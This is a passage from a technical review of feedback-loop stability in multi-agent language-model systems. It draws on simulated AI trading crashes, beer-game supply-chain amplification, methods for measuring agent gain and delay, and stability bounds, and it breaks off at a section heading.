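No comparable record exists for language-model traders, so the evidence comes from simulations. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, first asked three models what they would do with 300 shares in a range of market conditions. After a fake headline about a fraud investigation, GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases and the other two models sold in every case, nearly always the whole position. Without a headline, Luna never traded, DeepSeek V4 Flash usually sold after a large fall if it was already losing money, and Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes bought after a fall and sometimes sold.

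Wang and Saxena then simulated a market with one share worth $100, which other traders bought whenever its price was below $100 and sold whenever it was above. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, at staggered times, using the probabilities Wang and Saxena had measured. The table gives the deepest price fall in each run, averaged over 50 runs.

| Shock | No agents | 400 Luna agents | 400 DeepSeek agents | 400 Gemini agents |
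|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake headline | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Moderate sale by an outsider | 2.6% | 2.6% | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| Large sale, similar to 2010 | 9.2% | 9.2% | 17.3% | 10.8% |

The headline crash can happen without a feedback loop. Luna's agents ignore prices when there is no headline, but they crash the market as badly as the others because they all receive the same news and sell within four minutes. With DeepSeek agents, the market fell by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 92% of runs with 200, and all runs with 300.

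The other two shocks do involve a loop, since DeepSeek and Gemini agents sell when the price falls and so push it down further. Adding DeepSeek agents deepened the large crash from 9.2% to 13.8% with 200 agents, 17.3% with 400 and 23.7% with 800. These falls are smaller than a linear loop would produce. If 200 agents deepen the fall by half, they contribute a gain of one third, so 400 would triple the original fall to about 28% and 800 would make it grow without limit. The loop probably saturates because an agent that has sold its 300 shares has nothing left to sell.

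When DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the large crash deepened from 17.3% to 35.9%. These agents reinforce the fall, and the faster they act, the less time other traders have to buy what they sell. In a loop that corrects errors, by contrast, a shorter delay usually helps.

Variety helped, but only up to a point:

- With decision intervals between one and ten minutes, the headline crashed the market in 13% of runs with 400 agents instead of all of them. With 600 agents, it still did so in 97%.
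- An equal mix of the three models reduced the large crash from 17.3% to 12.8%, because a third of the agents now ignored prices.
- Giving the agents five investor personalities cut headline crashes among 200 DeepSeek agents from roughly nine runs in ten to 4%. But one of the personalities followed price trends, so 400 Luna agents, which had not affected the large crash before, now deepened it from 9.2% to 12.7%.

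It took more agents to crash a deeper market. When Wang and Saxena made the market five times as deep, 1,500 agents crashed it in every headline run. They note that 1,500 is about 1% of the agent-run trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, though those 1,500 accounts would all have to hold the same share and follow one model's decisions.

The size of the price loop is less certain than it appears in the table. Wang and Saxena estimated each selling probability from nine answers. When they resampled these answers, the chance that 300 DeepSeek agents would turn the moderate sale into a crash ranged from 40% to 100%, and for 800 Gemini agents it ranged from 0% to 100%. They also checked their headline results by having a live model make each decision at the simulated prices, and the results matched. But the live model was Luna, so the check provides little evidence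 about agents that sell because prices fall.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) varies the proportion of language-model traders instead of their number. In its market, the price moves with the average order per trader, so doubling every group leaves the gain unchanged. Replacing random traders with language models raises the gain, because more orders respond to the gap between price and true value. When the models received a roughly correct estimate of the true value, a higher share of them kept the price closer to that value. The models that corrected most strongly did best, so the gain was apparently still well below the point where correction becomes excessive.

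Ross and colleagues then gave every trader the same commentary, which described the estimate as 25–30% too high. When only language models traded, the price was on average five to seven times as far from the true value as when only random traders did. The loop may still have been stable, with the price settling at the level the commentary implied. Price volatility rose with the share of language models, but it also did so under neutral commentary.

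Shared errors matter even without feedback. If each agent's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between two agents is ρ, the variance of the average error of N agents is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as agents are added, but the second doesn't. Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 market scenarios and found a single-model variance of 0.021 and a floor of 0.010, so adding any number of models would remove only about half the variance. The correlation was higher between more capable models, and using models from different companies made no significant difference. The trend with capability rests on 21 pairs of the same seven models, so the pairs aren't independent.

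Other experiments suggest that language models don't always act alike. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found large differences between model families, and between buyers and sellers. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), a market with only AI traders produced price bubbles, but prompts that discouraged particular biases made the bubbles much smaller. According to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), language models in Federal Reserve experiments followed one another less than people did and relied mostly on their own information, but nobody has tested whether herding or independence prevails in live markets.

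## Amplification along a chain of agents

When each agent in a line responds to the one before it, a disturbance can grow much larger as it passes from agent to agent before leaving at the far end, even if every agent comes back to rest afterwards. The spectral radius doesn't measure this growth, since it can be zero for a line with no return path no matter how strongly the agents respond.

Engineers know this problem from lines of cars. *String stable integral control design for vehicle platoons with disturbances* (2020) calls a line "string stable" if disturbances shrink along it, however long the line is. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven car models with cruise control that adjusts to the car in front. They fitted a simple rule to each model's responses and found that none was string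 stable. They then drove seven identical cars behind a leader that slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each car braked harder than the one ahead, and the last fell below 25 mph, where its cruise control switched off. The drop in speed had grown from 6 mph to 25 mph, about 23% per car.

With the values that Gunter and colleagues fitted to this model, a single car behind a steady leader settles at its proper distance, so testing one car would not have revealed that disturbances grow from car to car. On a ring road, where the first car follows the last, this can make disturbances grow over time.

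### The beer game

The best-studied chain of decision-makers is the beer game, a management exercise from the 1960s. Four players each run one company: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor or a factory. Each week, the first three decide how many cases of beer to order from the next company up the chain, and the factory decides how many to produce. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. A case in stock typically costs its owner 0.5 a week, and a case owed to a customer costs 1.

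Each player runs a feedback loop that compares stock with a target and orders more when stock is low, but deliveries take weeks. Suppose a player is 12 cases short and an order takes three weeks to arrive. If the player orders 12 extra cases and waits, stock will return to target when they arrive. But a player who looks only at the stock on hand sees the same shortage for the next two weeks and orders 12 more each week. The 36 extra cases leave the player 24 over target, and the supplier sees three weeks of high orders followed by a collapse.

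This is the delayed correction described earlier. A three-week delivery corresponds to a delay of two rounds, since even an undelayed correction takes one round to act. If the player orders a fraction b of the shortage each week on top of normal demand, the loop is stable only if b is below 0.618. A player who first subtracts the extra cases already on their way corrects only the part of the shortage that no order yet covers. The beer still takes three weeks to arrive, but this removes the delay from the player's decision, and the loop is stable for any b below 2.

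People only partly account for these orders. *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman's 1989 experiment with human players, attributes their poor results to several "misperceptions of feedback". In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told every player how customer demand was distributed and removed the usual operational causes of large swings, but the swings remained.

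### How the links multiply

The bullwhip effect is the growth of order swings along a supply chain. It is usually measured by the bullwhip ratio, the variance of a company's orders divided by the variance of customer demand. If every company's orders have twice the variance of the orders it receives, the ratio is 2 at the retailer, 4 at the wholesaler, 8 at the distributor and 16 at the factory. The typical size of a swing is the square root of the variance, so it grows fourfold over the four links.

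A player can amplify orders without forgetting any that are in transit. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) analyse a textbook rule that forecasts demand from past orders and keeps enough beer, in stock or on its way, to cover θ weeks of it. If the forecast gives the latest order a weight of λ, each link multiplies the variance of independent random demand by

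Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

With a target of four weeks' demand and a weight of 10% on the latest order, Γ is 1.97. The amplification occurs because the player treats part of every random change as lasting. An unusually large order raises the forecast, and the player then orders enough to bring the stock up to four weeks of the higher forecast. Longer delays require a larger θ, which increases the gain.

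Long and colleagues prove that after k links the variance of orders is at least Γᵏ times that of customer demand. The variance can be higher because the rule amplifies rapid swings most, so each company passes on a signal that the next one amplifies more strongly. The proof assumes that orders can be negative, which real orders can't be.

### Three models and twelve periods

In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) had four copies of one language model run a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier, one company each, for 12 periods. Customer demand was 12 units per period, give or take 3. An order normally took three periods to arrive, and no company could order more than 60 units at a time. Amar tested three small models on three sets of random demand (seeds), each with and without a fire that stopped the supplier's production for three periods. The table gives the average bullwhip ratios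 without the fire.

| Who places the orders | Retailer | Distributor | Factory | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that passes each order on unchanged | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Textbook rule with a demand forecast | 5.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 30.0 | 65.1 | 130.4 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 11.7 | 10.7 | 52.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 13.1 |

Across both conditions, the models' ratios ranged from 7 to 25 at the retailer and from 13 to 179 at the supplier. Since the textbook rule also reached 41, a high ratio doesn't show that a model has reasoned badly. Without the fire, Luna's ratio was about the same at the supplier as at the retailer, so nearly all of its amplification happened at the first link.

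The highest ratios are close to the most the game allows. Orders between 0 and 60 units can't have a variance above 900. If demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 9 to 15, its variance is 4, so the ratio can't go much above 225. DeepSeek's supplier had an average ratio of 179 with the fire, so its production must often have swung between almost nothing and almost full capacity.

Amar attributes much of the amplification to ordering in batches. DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions, although ordering more often would have cost nothing extra. Batching alone can produce a high ratio of order variance to demand variance. A retailer that orders 24 units every other period, instead of 12 every period, buys the same amount, but its orders have a variance of 144. If demand has a variance of 4, the ratio is 36. The models' explanations for their orders included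 references to incoming shipments, so they may have been tracking what was in transit and still ordered in bursts.

Technical failures also added disturbances. In the first round of games, 22 of the 288 requests to DeepSeek and 8 of the requests to Luna returned no usable answer, and the program treated each as an order for zero units. Amar reran both models with fewer failures, but the published results still include seven such missing answers from DeepSeek.

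The reruns also showed that three seeds can establish little. In Luna's games with the fire, demand was identical in both rounds and no requests failed, yet the supplier's ratio for one seed rose from 8.0 to 134.2. The supplier's average ratio rose from 36.2 to 85.4, while the retailer's rose only from 10.5 to 12.1. In the second round, Luna's factory ratio was about six times as high with the fire as without it. In the first round, the ratio was almost the same with and without the fire, though some of that round's games without the fire included failed requests.

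Amar draws only two conclusions that hold in both rounds. DeepSeek and Luna amplified more than the rule that passes orders on, and DeepSeek also amplified more than the textbook rule at every company. GLM's results come from a single round.

### Chains that did not amplify

Language models don't always produce a bullwhip effect. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) ran four recent models through a 40-day beer game in which an importer replaced the distributor. Across ten sets of random demand in normal conditions, every model's average bullwhip ratio was below 1 at every company. The ratio for an ordering rule based on Sterman's human players rose from 0.75 at the retailer to 3.76 at the factory.

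Joo and colleagues told every company the distribution of customer demand, so the factory didn't have to infer it from other companies' orders. Amar gave a forecast only to the retailer. But the two studies also used different models and rules, so this may not explain why their results differed.

Joo and colleagues also estimated how much weight each model gave to stock in transit, relative to stock on hand. For Sterman's players, the figure was 34%. Depending on the company, it was 69–90% for GPT-6.1 Terra, 47–80% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 52–84% for Claude Opus 5.5. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, it was 27% at the importer and 13% at the wholesaler. At the other two companies, Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered slightly more when more stock was already on its way.

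Sonnet's neglect of the stock in transit didn't cause amplification, probably because Sonnet made up only 6–8% of a stock shortage per day. Orders took four days to arrive. With that delay, even a player who completely ignored orders in transit could correct up to 44% of a shortage per day without becoming unstable, and up to 10% without overshooting. The result was a calm chain, but it held more stock and cost 77% more than one run by a simple rule that always ordered up to a fixed target.

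A warning that a typhoon might close the importer's port disrupted this stability. All four companies received it, and with three of the models even the retailer and the wholesaler stocked up, although the port didn't supply them directly. When the port closed after a stronger second warning, Sonnet's ratios rose to 1.47 at the importer and 1.43 at the factory. Its wholesaler had taken so much of the importer's stock that the importer's backlog was three times as large as without a warning.

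### Thirty runs of the same game

Amar's reruns suggest that the differences between identical games also grow along the chain. Long and colleagues measured this directly by having four copies of Qwen-3 4B play the same 25-week beer game 30 times with identical customer demand, then comparing the orders that each company placed in the same week of different runs. The retailer's orders varied little. The spread was larger at the wholesaler and largest at the distributor and the factory, and it also grew from week to week. The orders spread out in the same way even when demand was constant at four cases a week.

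Their linear model shows how this can happen. Each company adds its own random variation to its orders, and the companies above amplify it. If a company orders one case too many by chance, its next order is one case smaller, so a random error with variance σ² adds 2σ² to the variance of its orders. With σ² = 1 and Γ = 2, the variance is at least 2 at the retailer, 6 at the wholesaler, 14 at the distributor and 30 at the factory. In this model, the variance at any one company also rises from week to week before levelling off, so growth over 25 weeks is not evidence that the variance will grow without limit.

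Long and colleagues next tried a common remedy for random variation, in which each agent drew 10 or 100 answers for every decision and placed the most frequent order. The runs varied as much as before, and using the median answer gave similar results. They conclude that the problem is a deficient ordering policy rather than chance in the model's sampling.

Their linear model doesn't explain why voting failed completely. In that model, halving the variance of the noise that the agents add would halve every company's variance. Voting could fail if the answers fell into two groups of similar size, such as small orders and very large ones, because chance would still decide which group won. The distribution of the 100 answers behind a single order would show whether this happened.

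### A better model, a cap or training

Choosing a better model had the largest effect on cost. In a 20-week game, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini reduced the chain's total cost by 70%. But newer models weren't always more consistent. GPT-4o mini's costs varied by 13% of their average, the lowest figure in the comparison, while GPT-5 mini's varied by 45% in the 25-week game. GPT-4o mini's costs were still more than twice those of the average human team.

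Two simpler changes reduced costs without altering the models. A budget cap, which is a form of damping, stopped agents from placing huge orders when they ran out of stock. It cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. Telling every company what customers were currently buying cut costs by 18%, 38% and 25%, respectively. Adding five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its volatility helped GPT-4o mini further, but the more advanced models did worse with this extra information than with the current figure alone.

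Long and colleagues also trained Qwen-3 4B by reinforcement learning. The training program ran groups of simulated games and made orders more likely if they led to lower costs than the same company's orders in the other games. All four companies used and updated one shared model. The table compares the results with those of capping each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand.

| Qwen-3 4B, 30 runs of 25 weeks | Average cost | Variation between runs | Highest cost |
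|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Budget cap | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

Training reduced the average cost more than the cap did, which supports the view that the original policy was poor. But the cap reduced the relative variation just as much without retraining the model. Setting the cap requires a reasonable estimate of future demand, because a loose cap has little effect and a tight one prevents agents from responding to real changes.

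Sharing demand data gave the same models a signal that the other companies' orders hadn't distorted, and costs fell. Changes to the model and to the limits on its orders also helped, so the instability can't be attributed to the policy alone. In their appendix, Long and colleagues trace it to the interaction between variable decisions, delays and separate ordering.

Long and colleagues also trained a separate model for each company on that company's own costs, which led to higher costs than no training. They take this as evidence that training needs cost information from the whole chain. However, the successful training also scored each order by the later costs of the company that placed it, because this worked better than scoring by the whole chain's costs. The important difference may therefore be that the four companies shared one model in the successful training.

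### Comparison with human players

Long and colleagues report that costs in their best set-up were 80% lower than the student teams' average in the 20-week game. The model is Qwen-3 4B in the text but Qwen2.5 3B Instruct in the appendix, which gives the same figures. A few very bad games raised the average cost for the 11 student teams to 3,207, while the median was 1,735. GPT-5 mini without any help averaged 2,142, which is between the students' median and average.

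The same problem affects the comparison of order variance in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, April 2026). They ran 32 games of 20 periods for each arrangement of models and compared the results with two existing samples of human players. Every chain in the table used one model throughout.

| Players | Average order variance | Median | Median with shared inventory data |
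|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39 | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29 | 12.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 | 31 | 13.9 | 11.9 |
| People, UT Dallas | 8,434 | 20.5 | 17.6 |
| People, UW–Madison | 1,148 | 30.9 | 19.8 |

On average, people were far more erratic than any model, but the medians were much closer, and GPT-4.1's median was higher than the UT Dallas players'. The models mostly avoided the rare disastrous game. Customer demand had a variance of only about 6.7, so a typical model-run company still amplified it.

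All the models gave too little weight to orders in transit, as people do. When Jiang and colleagues showed every company the stock and backlog of the whole chain, order variance fell, even though all the models still underweighted these orders.

Jiang and colleagues also replaced one agent at a time with a stronger model that reasons at greater length. Replacing the retailer's agent moderately reduced order variance. Replacing the agent at any company further up the chain lowered that company's costs but raised the chain's order variance and total cost. The stronger agent still saw only the distorted orders from below, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that it reacted to them more forcefully. Using the stronger model at all four companies reduced both order variance and total cost.

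## Measuring gain and delay in language-model agents

In most of the examples so far, someone chose the gains and delays or could read them from a program. How strongly a language model reacts to a longer message or another agent's opinion isn't specified in advance, so an engineer has to measure it. The usual method is to break the loop, measure each agent's response separately, and calculate how the closed loop will behave.

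### Breaking the loop

Suppose two agents write to each other and their messages seem to be getting longer. To measure the loop gain, an engineer takes a typical message from the second agent, makes a copy that is 50 words longer, and sends each version to the first agent many times with the same instructions, history and documents. The first agent's slope is the difference in average reply length divided by 50. Repeating the test with the roles reversed gives the second agent's slope, and the loop gain is the product of the two slopes.

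A transcript of the agents' running conversation is a poor way to measure gain and delay, because both agents may write more when the task gets harder, even if neither responds to the length of the other's messages.

Replies to identical messages vary, so each slope is uncertain. If reply lengths have a standard deviation of s words and the engineer collects n replies to each version, the standard error of the slope is

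(s/50) √(2/n)

With s = 35, it takes 98 replies to each version to bring this down to 0.1. Suppose the slopes then come out at 0.8 and 1.1. The predicted gain is 0.88, which would make the loop stable, but the standard error of the product is about

√((1.1 × 0.1)² + (0.8 × 0.1)²) = 0.136

so the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.61 to 1.15. After five trips round the loop, 50 extra words would shrink to about 4 at the lower end and grow to about 100 at the upper end. To bring the upper end below one, the engineer would need about five times as many replies, or nearly 2,000 in all. Inserting 100 words instead of 50 would halve the standard error, but only if the response is still roughly a straight line over that range.

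To find the delay, the engineer changes a single message, returns to the usual input, and sees which later replies shift. An agent with a memory file may respond over several rounds, and each lag then has its own slope. Finally, the engineer closes the loop, inserts 50 extra words, and compares the result with the prediction. At a gain of 0.88, the excess should fall to 44, 39 and 34 words on successive trips around the loop.

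When a loop runs without delay, its records aren't enough to separate the effect of the agent's current error from the effect of the verifier's feedback. In Itkin's model of verification, an agent's next error is *a* times its current error minus *b* times the error that the verifier saw. If the verifier saw the current error, only the difference *a* − *b* affects the data. An agent with *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.6 and another with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.8 both keep a fifth of their error each round, so their records match. With a delay of two rounds, only the first is stable. To separate *a* from *b*, an engineer has to vary the verifier's message independently of the agent's current error.

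### Turning text into numbers

A message's length is easy to count, but engineers usually care more about its meaning. To measure that, they can have another model score the message for traits such as confidence or hostility, or they can use an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* tracks a loop by the distances between its successive embeddings. Distances have no sign, so a distance from the resting point can't show whether the loop has overshot it.

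Some replies can't be scored on the scale. In Itkin's study of factual questions, abstentions left so many scores missing that even the direction of the delay's effect was unclear. An engineer can instead treat the chance of abstaining as a second quantity with its own slope.

Gain is also hard to measure when an agent's response jumps instead of changing gradually. Suppose a reviewing agent either accepts a draft or asks for a 200-word cut, and the chance of a cut rises from 10% to 90% over a range of 50 words. Averaged over many replies, the agent removes 3.2 words for each extra word in that range, which is too strong a correction for a stable loop even without a delay. Measured over a 400-word range, the slope is at most 0.5, so the same agent appears stable. Testing disturbances of several sizes would reveal the difference.

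Any slope also depends on what else is in the agent's context. The checklist in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* requires researchers to state how each new message enters the context, because text that stays there can influence every later reply, while text that the next message replaces acts only once. It also requires pairs of undisturbed runs, which show how often the outcome differs by chance. If 30% of those pairs disagree, then 35% disagreement after a disturbance is mostly sampling noise. This noise can be large, as in Amar's supply-chain reruns, which gave very different results with identical demand.

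Such tests need many runs. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) describes a test for a coding agent and its harness, the program that supplies a model's instructions, tools and memory. The test would use 50 tasks and two kinds of disturbance, with 50 runs for each combination. That makes 5,000 runs, plus the undisturbed ones. The paper leaves carrying out the test to future work.

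### Slopes from real models

Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, come closest to carrying out the procedure. They had an agent read answers from five other agents, then asked it yes-or-no questions about one of 56 human values, such as detachment or true friendship. Some of the five had prompts that pushed them toward an extreme. A judging model scored every answer from 0 to 10. The slope was the change in the agent's score for each point of change in the average score of the answers it had read.

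Averaged over all the values, the slopes were 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.41 for GPT-4o, 0.45 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.56 for Qwen3-8B and 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B. If every agent in a group reads the group's average, a shared shift in opinion is multiplied by the slope each round, so these averages, all below 1, predict stability. Individual slopes can be much closer to 1. At 0.98, the highest of three slopes that Liu and colleagues compared, 82% of a shift would remain after ten rounds, whereas at 0.28, the lowest, 8% would remain after two.

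Liu and colleagues then passed opinions through successive layers of five agents, which is equivalent to a loop whose agents remember only the last round. As expected from the slopes, the shift persisted for the value with a slope of 0.98 and soon faded for the one with a slope of 0.28. This supports the method, at least for ranking three values.

The slopes may not carry over to other settings. When the five answers were more varied, the slopes rose even though the average score was about the same, and a prompt that encouraged openness generally raised them too. In a more realistic test, a planner passed work to a drafter and then a reviser, and only the planner's instructions promoted a particular value. For the two values tested, the shift shrank by at most 0.11 points along the chain, much less than slopes of 0.3 to 0.6 would suggest. Liu and colleagues describe their slopes as comparisons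 within one protocol, not as constants of the models.

Another way to break a loop is to replace one agent with a script. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) measures how changing the way a game is presented affects a model's cooperation, first against scripted opponents and then against another language model. Comparing the two results shows whether interaction between models amplifies the effect. One of the four scripts, Tit-for-Tat, copies the model's previous move, so it leaves a feedback loop in place.

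### Predictions from the network alone

Measuring slopes is slow, so some researchers have tried to predict behaviour from the communication network alone. The results are mixed.

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), agents on random networks discussed a topic over several rounds. If each agent moved to a weighted average of the opinions it read, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of weights would be 1, because a shared opinion persists. The second-largest, λ₂, would give the share of disagreement that survives each round, so disagreement would halve in

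ln 2 / ln(1/λ₂)

rounds, or about 1 round for λ₂ = 0.5 and 6.6 rounds for λ₂ = 0.9. The agents didn't follow the averaging rule, since the model's own leanings on each topic strongly influenced the outcome. Disagreement still shrank exponentially, though, and it took longer to halve when λ₂ was larger, as the theory predicts.

*Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (May 2026) was less successful. Copies of a small Qwen model applied a set of arithmetic rules over 12 steps, in three arrangements. In the chain, a different agent made each update. In the star, four agents proposed each update and a judge combined their proposals. In the mesh, four agents made proposals, read one another's, revised their own and voted. The spectral radius of the paper's matrix was 1 for the chain, which has no return path, and 10 for the star and the mesh, so the chain should have been the safest. Over 100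 trials, it had the largest total error:

| | Chain | Mesh | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral radius | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Total error over 12 steps | 2,094 | 1,241 | 1,184 |
| Change in the final number after a 15-unit disturbance | 238 | 247 | 444 |

The paper's explanation is that random errors accumulated. A spectral radius describes how an existing error grows or shrinks, but it doesn't account for new errors. If each agent passes on the whole error it received and adds an independent error with variance σ², the variance after t steps is tσ², even though no agent amplifies the error it received. Averaging four independent proposals reduces the added variance to σ²/4, so the chain's total error should be twice as large as the others'. It was 1.77 times the star's and 1.69 times the mesh's. Chance could easily explain why the ratio for the star was below 2, but less easily why the ratio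 for the mesh was.

Accumulated noise is probably only part of the explanation, because the model applies only when errors are small and the rule doesn't magnify them. In this task, agents multiply numbers below 70 by 1.25 and larger ones by 0.75, and also add or subtract another amount. Depending on the other variables, reporting 69.9 instead of 70.1 can change the next number from about 44 to about 97. Once the correct number is between 34 and 116, the rules keep it there, yet the chain's average error was about 175 per step. Unless the trials began with much larger numbers, some agents must have misapplied the rules badly.

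The paper also proposes a corrected gain, which multiplies the spectral radius by a factor for averaging. This factor is 1 for the chain and about 0.5 for the star and the mesh, so the corrected gain is 1 for the chain and about 5 for the other two. The chain still ranks as safest, although the paper says the correction reverses the order.

The matrix's condition number did rank the arrangements correctly by sensitivity to a disturbance. But the difference between the chain and the mesh is well within sampling error, and the paper doesn't report how far apart two undisturbed runs would end up.

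### Growth in a stable loop

Even without new errors, the temporary growth that a stable loop allows can last for many rounds. Suppose two agents each keep 90% of their own error from one round to the next. The first agent also takes on the whole of the second agent's error, while the second ignores the first. The spectral radius is 0.9, so every disturbance eventually dies out. If the second agent starts with an error of 1 and the first with none, the first agent's error after t rounds is

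t × 0.9ᵗ⁻¹

This rises to 3.9 by round 9 and doesn't fall below 1 until round 35. Its values in the first five rounds are 1, 1.8, 2.4, 2.9 and 3.3, so a five-round experiment would show only growth.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (June 2026) states that the size of an error after t rounds is at most its original size times the spectral radius to the power t. The example above violates this bound in the first round. The bound holds when the influence matrix is symmetric, but influence between agents is often stronger in one direction.

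The paper's experiments measured how often agents made false claims. Six agents, using three models, answered 1,317 questions over five rounds, and an automated verifier checked their individual claims. The paper interprets the results using the matrix of adoption probabilities described earlier. It assumes the probabilities follow an S-shaped function of the source's confidence, the disagreement between the agents and their positions in the network, but gives no values for the function's weights or the spectral radius. In the published algorithm, the probabilities determine whether an agent receives another's answer, so they describe how the program routes messages rather than how strongly a model responds to them.

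The paper also reports a "reproduction number", the average of the matrix's row sums, and treats values below one as a sign that false claims will die out. This test is unreliable. If three of the six agents adopt one another's claims with probability 0.9 and the others adopt nothing, the reproduction number is 0.9 but the spectral radius is 1.8. In the experiments, agents in a ring had a reproduction number of 0.86, yet false claims increased by 18%.

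A stable loop could produce this increase if agents keep making new false claims. Suppose 86% of the false-claim rate carries over each round and new claims add 2 percentage points. A rate starting at 8% reaches 10.8% by the fifth round and settles at about 14%.

The most severe attack, a corrupted verifier, shows a similar pattern, with the share of false claims rising from 8.9% to 11.2%, 13.6%, 15.1% and 16.4% over five rounds. *Collective Hallucination* describes the spread as self-sustaining and gives a reproduction number of 1.21, but the later increases are smaller, as in a loop that is settling. Five rounds are too few to be sure, and a runaway loop would also slow down as it approached a limit. The paper reports an amplification factor of 1.45 for this attack, defined as the last round's rate divided by the first round's. The published rates give 1.84, and the paper doesn't explain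 the difference.

### Bounds for a stability guarantee

Instead of an exact gain, an engineer could look for upper limits on everything that might destabilise the loop. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, do this for a single agent that can adjust a controller, switch between controllers, call slow tools or change its own goals. Leaving out the terms for changes in goals and structure, the loop is stable if

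γ > L r + β τ + (ln ν)/T

Here γ is the rate at which the loop recovers if the agent changes nothing. The agent adjusts the controller's parameters at a speed of at most r, and L is the loop's sensitivity to those adjustments. The longest total delay is τ, and β is how much each second of delay reduces the stability margin. T is the average time between switches, and ν limits how much a switch can increase the measure of disturbance used in the proof. Adjustments, delay and switching all reduce the same margin, so an agent that takes longer to think must switch less often. Switching can destabilise a loop even if every controller is stable, because each switch may restart the temporary growth described above. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a loop that fails it may still be stable.

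Eslami and Yu tested the condition on simulated systems with two variables and no language model. One run left a margin of 0.217 and converged, while the other exceeded its budget by 4.66 and diverged, so neither was close to the predicted boundary. A separate test measured the shortest safe time between switches when there was no delay. The predicted time was 1.30 seconds, but the paper reports the observed time as 1.2 seconds in one place and 1.35 seconds in another. The 1.35-second figure would contradict the guarantee.

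The estimate of γ also seems too high. Eslami and Yu take 0.609 from the matrix of the slower controller, but their simulation includes a delayed feedback term that still acts when the delay is zero. Including that term lowers the slowest recovery rate to about 0.10. With that value, the condition would no longer guarantee stability even for the run that converged. Bounding these quantities for a language model would be harder, since nobody has its equations. Eslami and Yu leave that problem to future work. They also note that when different agents control the learning speed, the delays and the switching, no agent can check the condition alone.

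Du and Chan's proposed stability condition also requires, for every error size ε, a known upper limit on the probability that the model's output is further than ε from the ideal one. They acknowledge that no such limit is available in general, partly because models can be confident when they are wrong. Even a small probability of a large error matters in a loop that runs for a long time. If 1% of calls produce a dangerously large error, independently of one another, the chance of at least one such error in 100 calls is 63%. Du and Chan also found no benchmark that scores whether a control loop stays stable when a language model disturbs it.

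The studies in this section contain a few related measurements for real models, but none is the bound that the theory needs.

| Bound in the theory | Closest measurement for a language model |
|---|---|
| Longest delay | Average response times of 2.6 to 5.6 seconds for three models in *Collective Hallucination* |
| Strongest response to an input | Average slopes of 0.32 to 0.61 for five models in *ValueFlow* |
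| Probability of an error larger than ε | How often models make false claims, but not how far a false claim would move a controller |
| Speed at which the agent adjusts the controller | None |
| Largest effect of a switch | None |

Delay is the easiest of these to bound, because an engineer can set a time limit on each call. Du and Chan treat a call that exceeds the limit as a lost message, and the controller then keeps its previous settings.

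## Tests that separate a loop fault from an agent fault

When a group of agents oscillates or runs away, an engineer has to decide whether to repair one of the agents or the connections between them. In an agent fault, one agent breaks its specification, for example by repeating a request on a timer regardless of what it observes. In a loop fault, every agent meets its specification but the group is still unstable. A group can have both faults at once.

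### Why sensitivity can't divide the blame

Comparing the agents' influence on the loop gain doesn't show which one is at fault, because the same percentage change in either agent's response has the same effect on the gain. Suppose a reviewing agent adds 0.5 comments for every extra line of text, and a drafting agent adds 2.4 lines for every extra comment. The loop gain is 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.2, so the text keeps growing. A 1% cut in either response lowers the gain by 1%, to 1.188. A cut of just over one sixth in either response alone would restore stability, by bringing the reviewer's below 0.417 or the drafter's below 2.

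The size of each agent's response depends on the units, so a response above one doesn't show that the drafting agent is worse. If the engineer counts text in blocks of ten lines, the reviewing agent adds 5 comments per block and the drafting agent adds 0.24 blocks per comment. The reviewing agent now has the larger response, but the gain is still 1.2.

Sensitivities don't add up to shares of blame either. If a program passes the comments from one agent to the other, its response of 1 is a third factor in the product, and the loop would also stabilise if the program dropped just over a sixth of the extra comments. Sensitivity therefore shows where a repair would work, but to find a fault, the engineer also needs a standard for each agent. The drafting agent would break a specification that allows at most 2 extra lines per comment but meet one that allows 3.

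### Four tests and how they mislead

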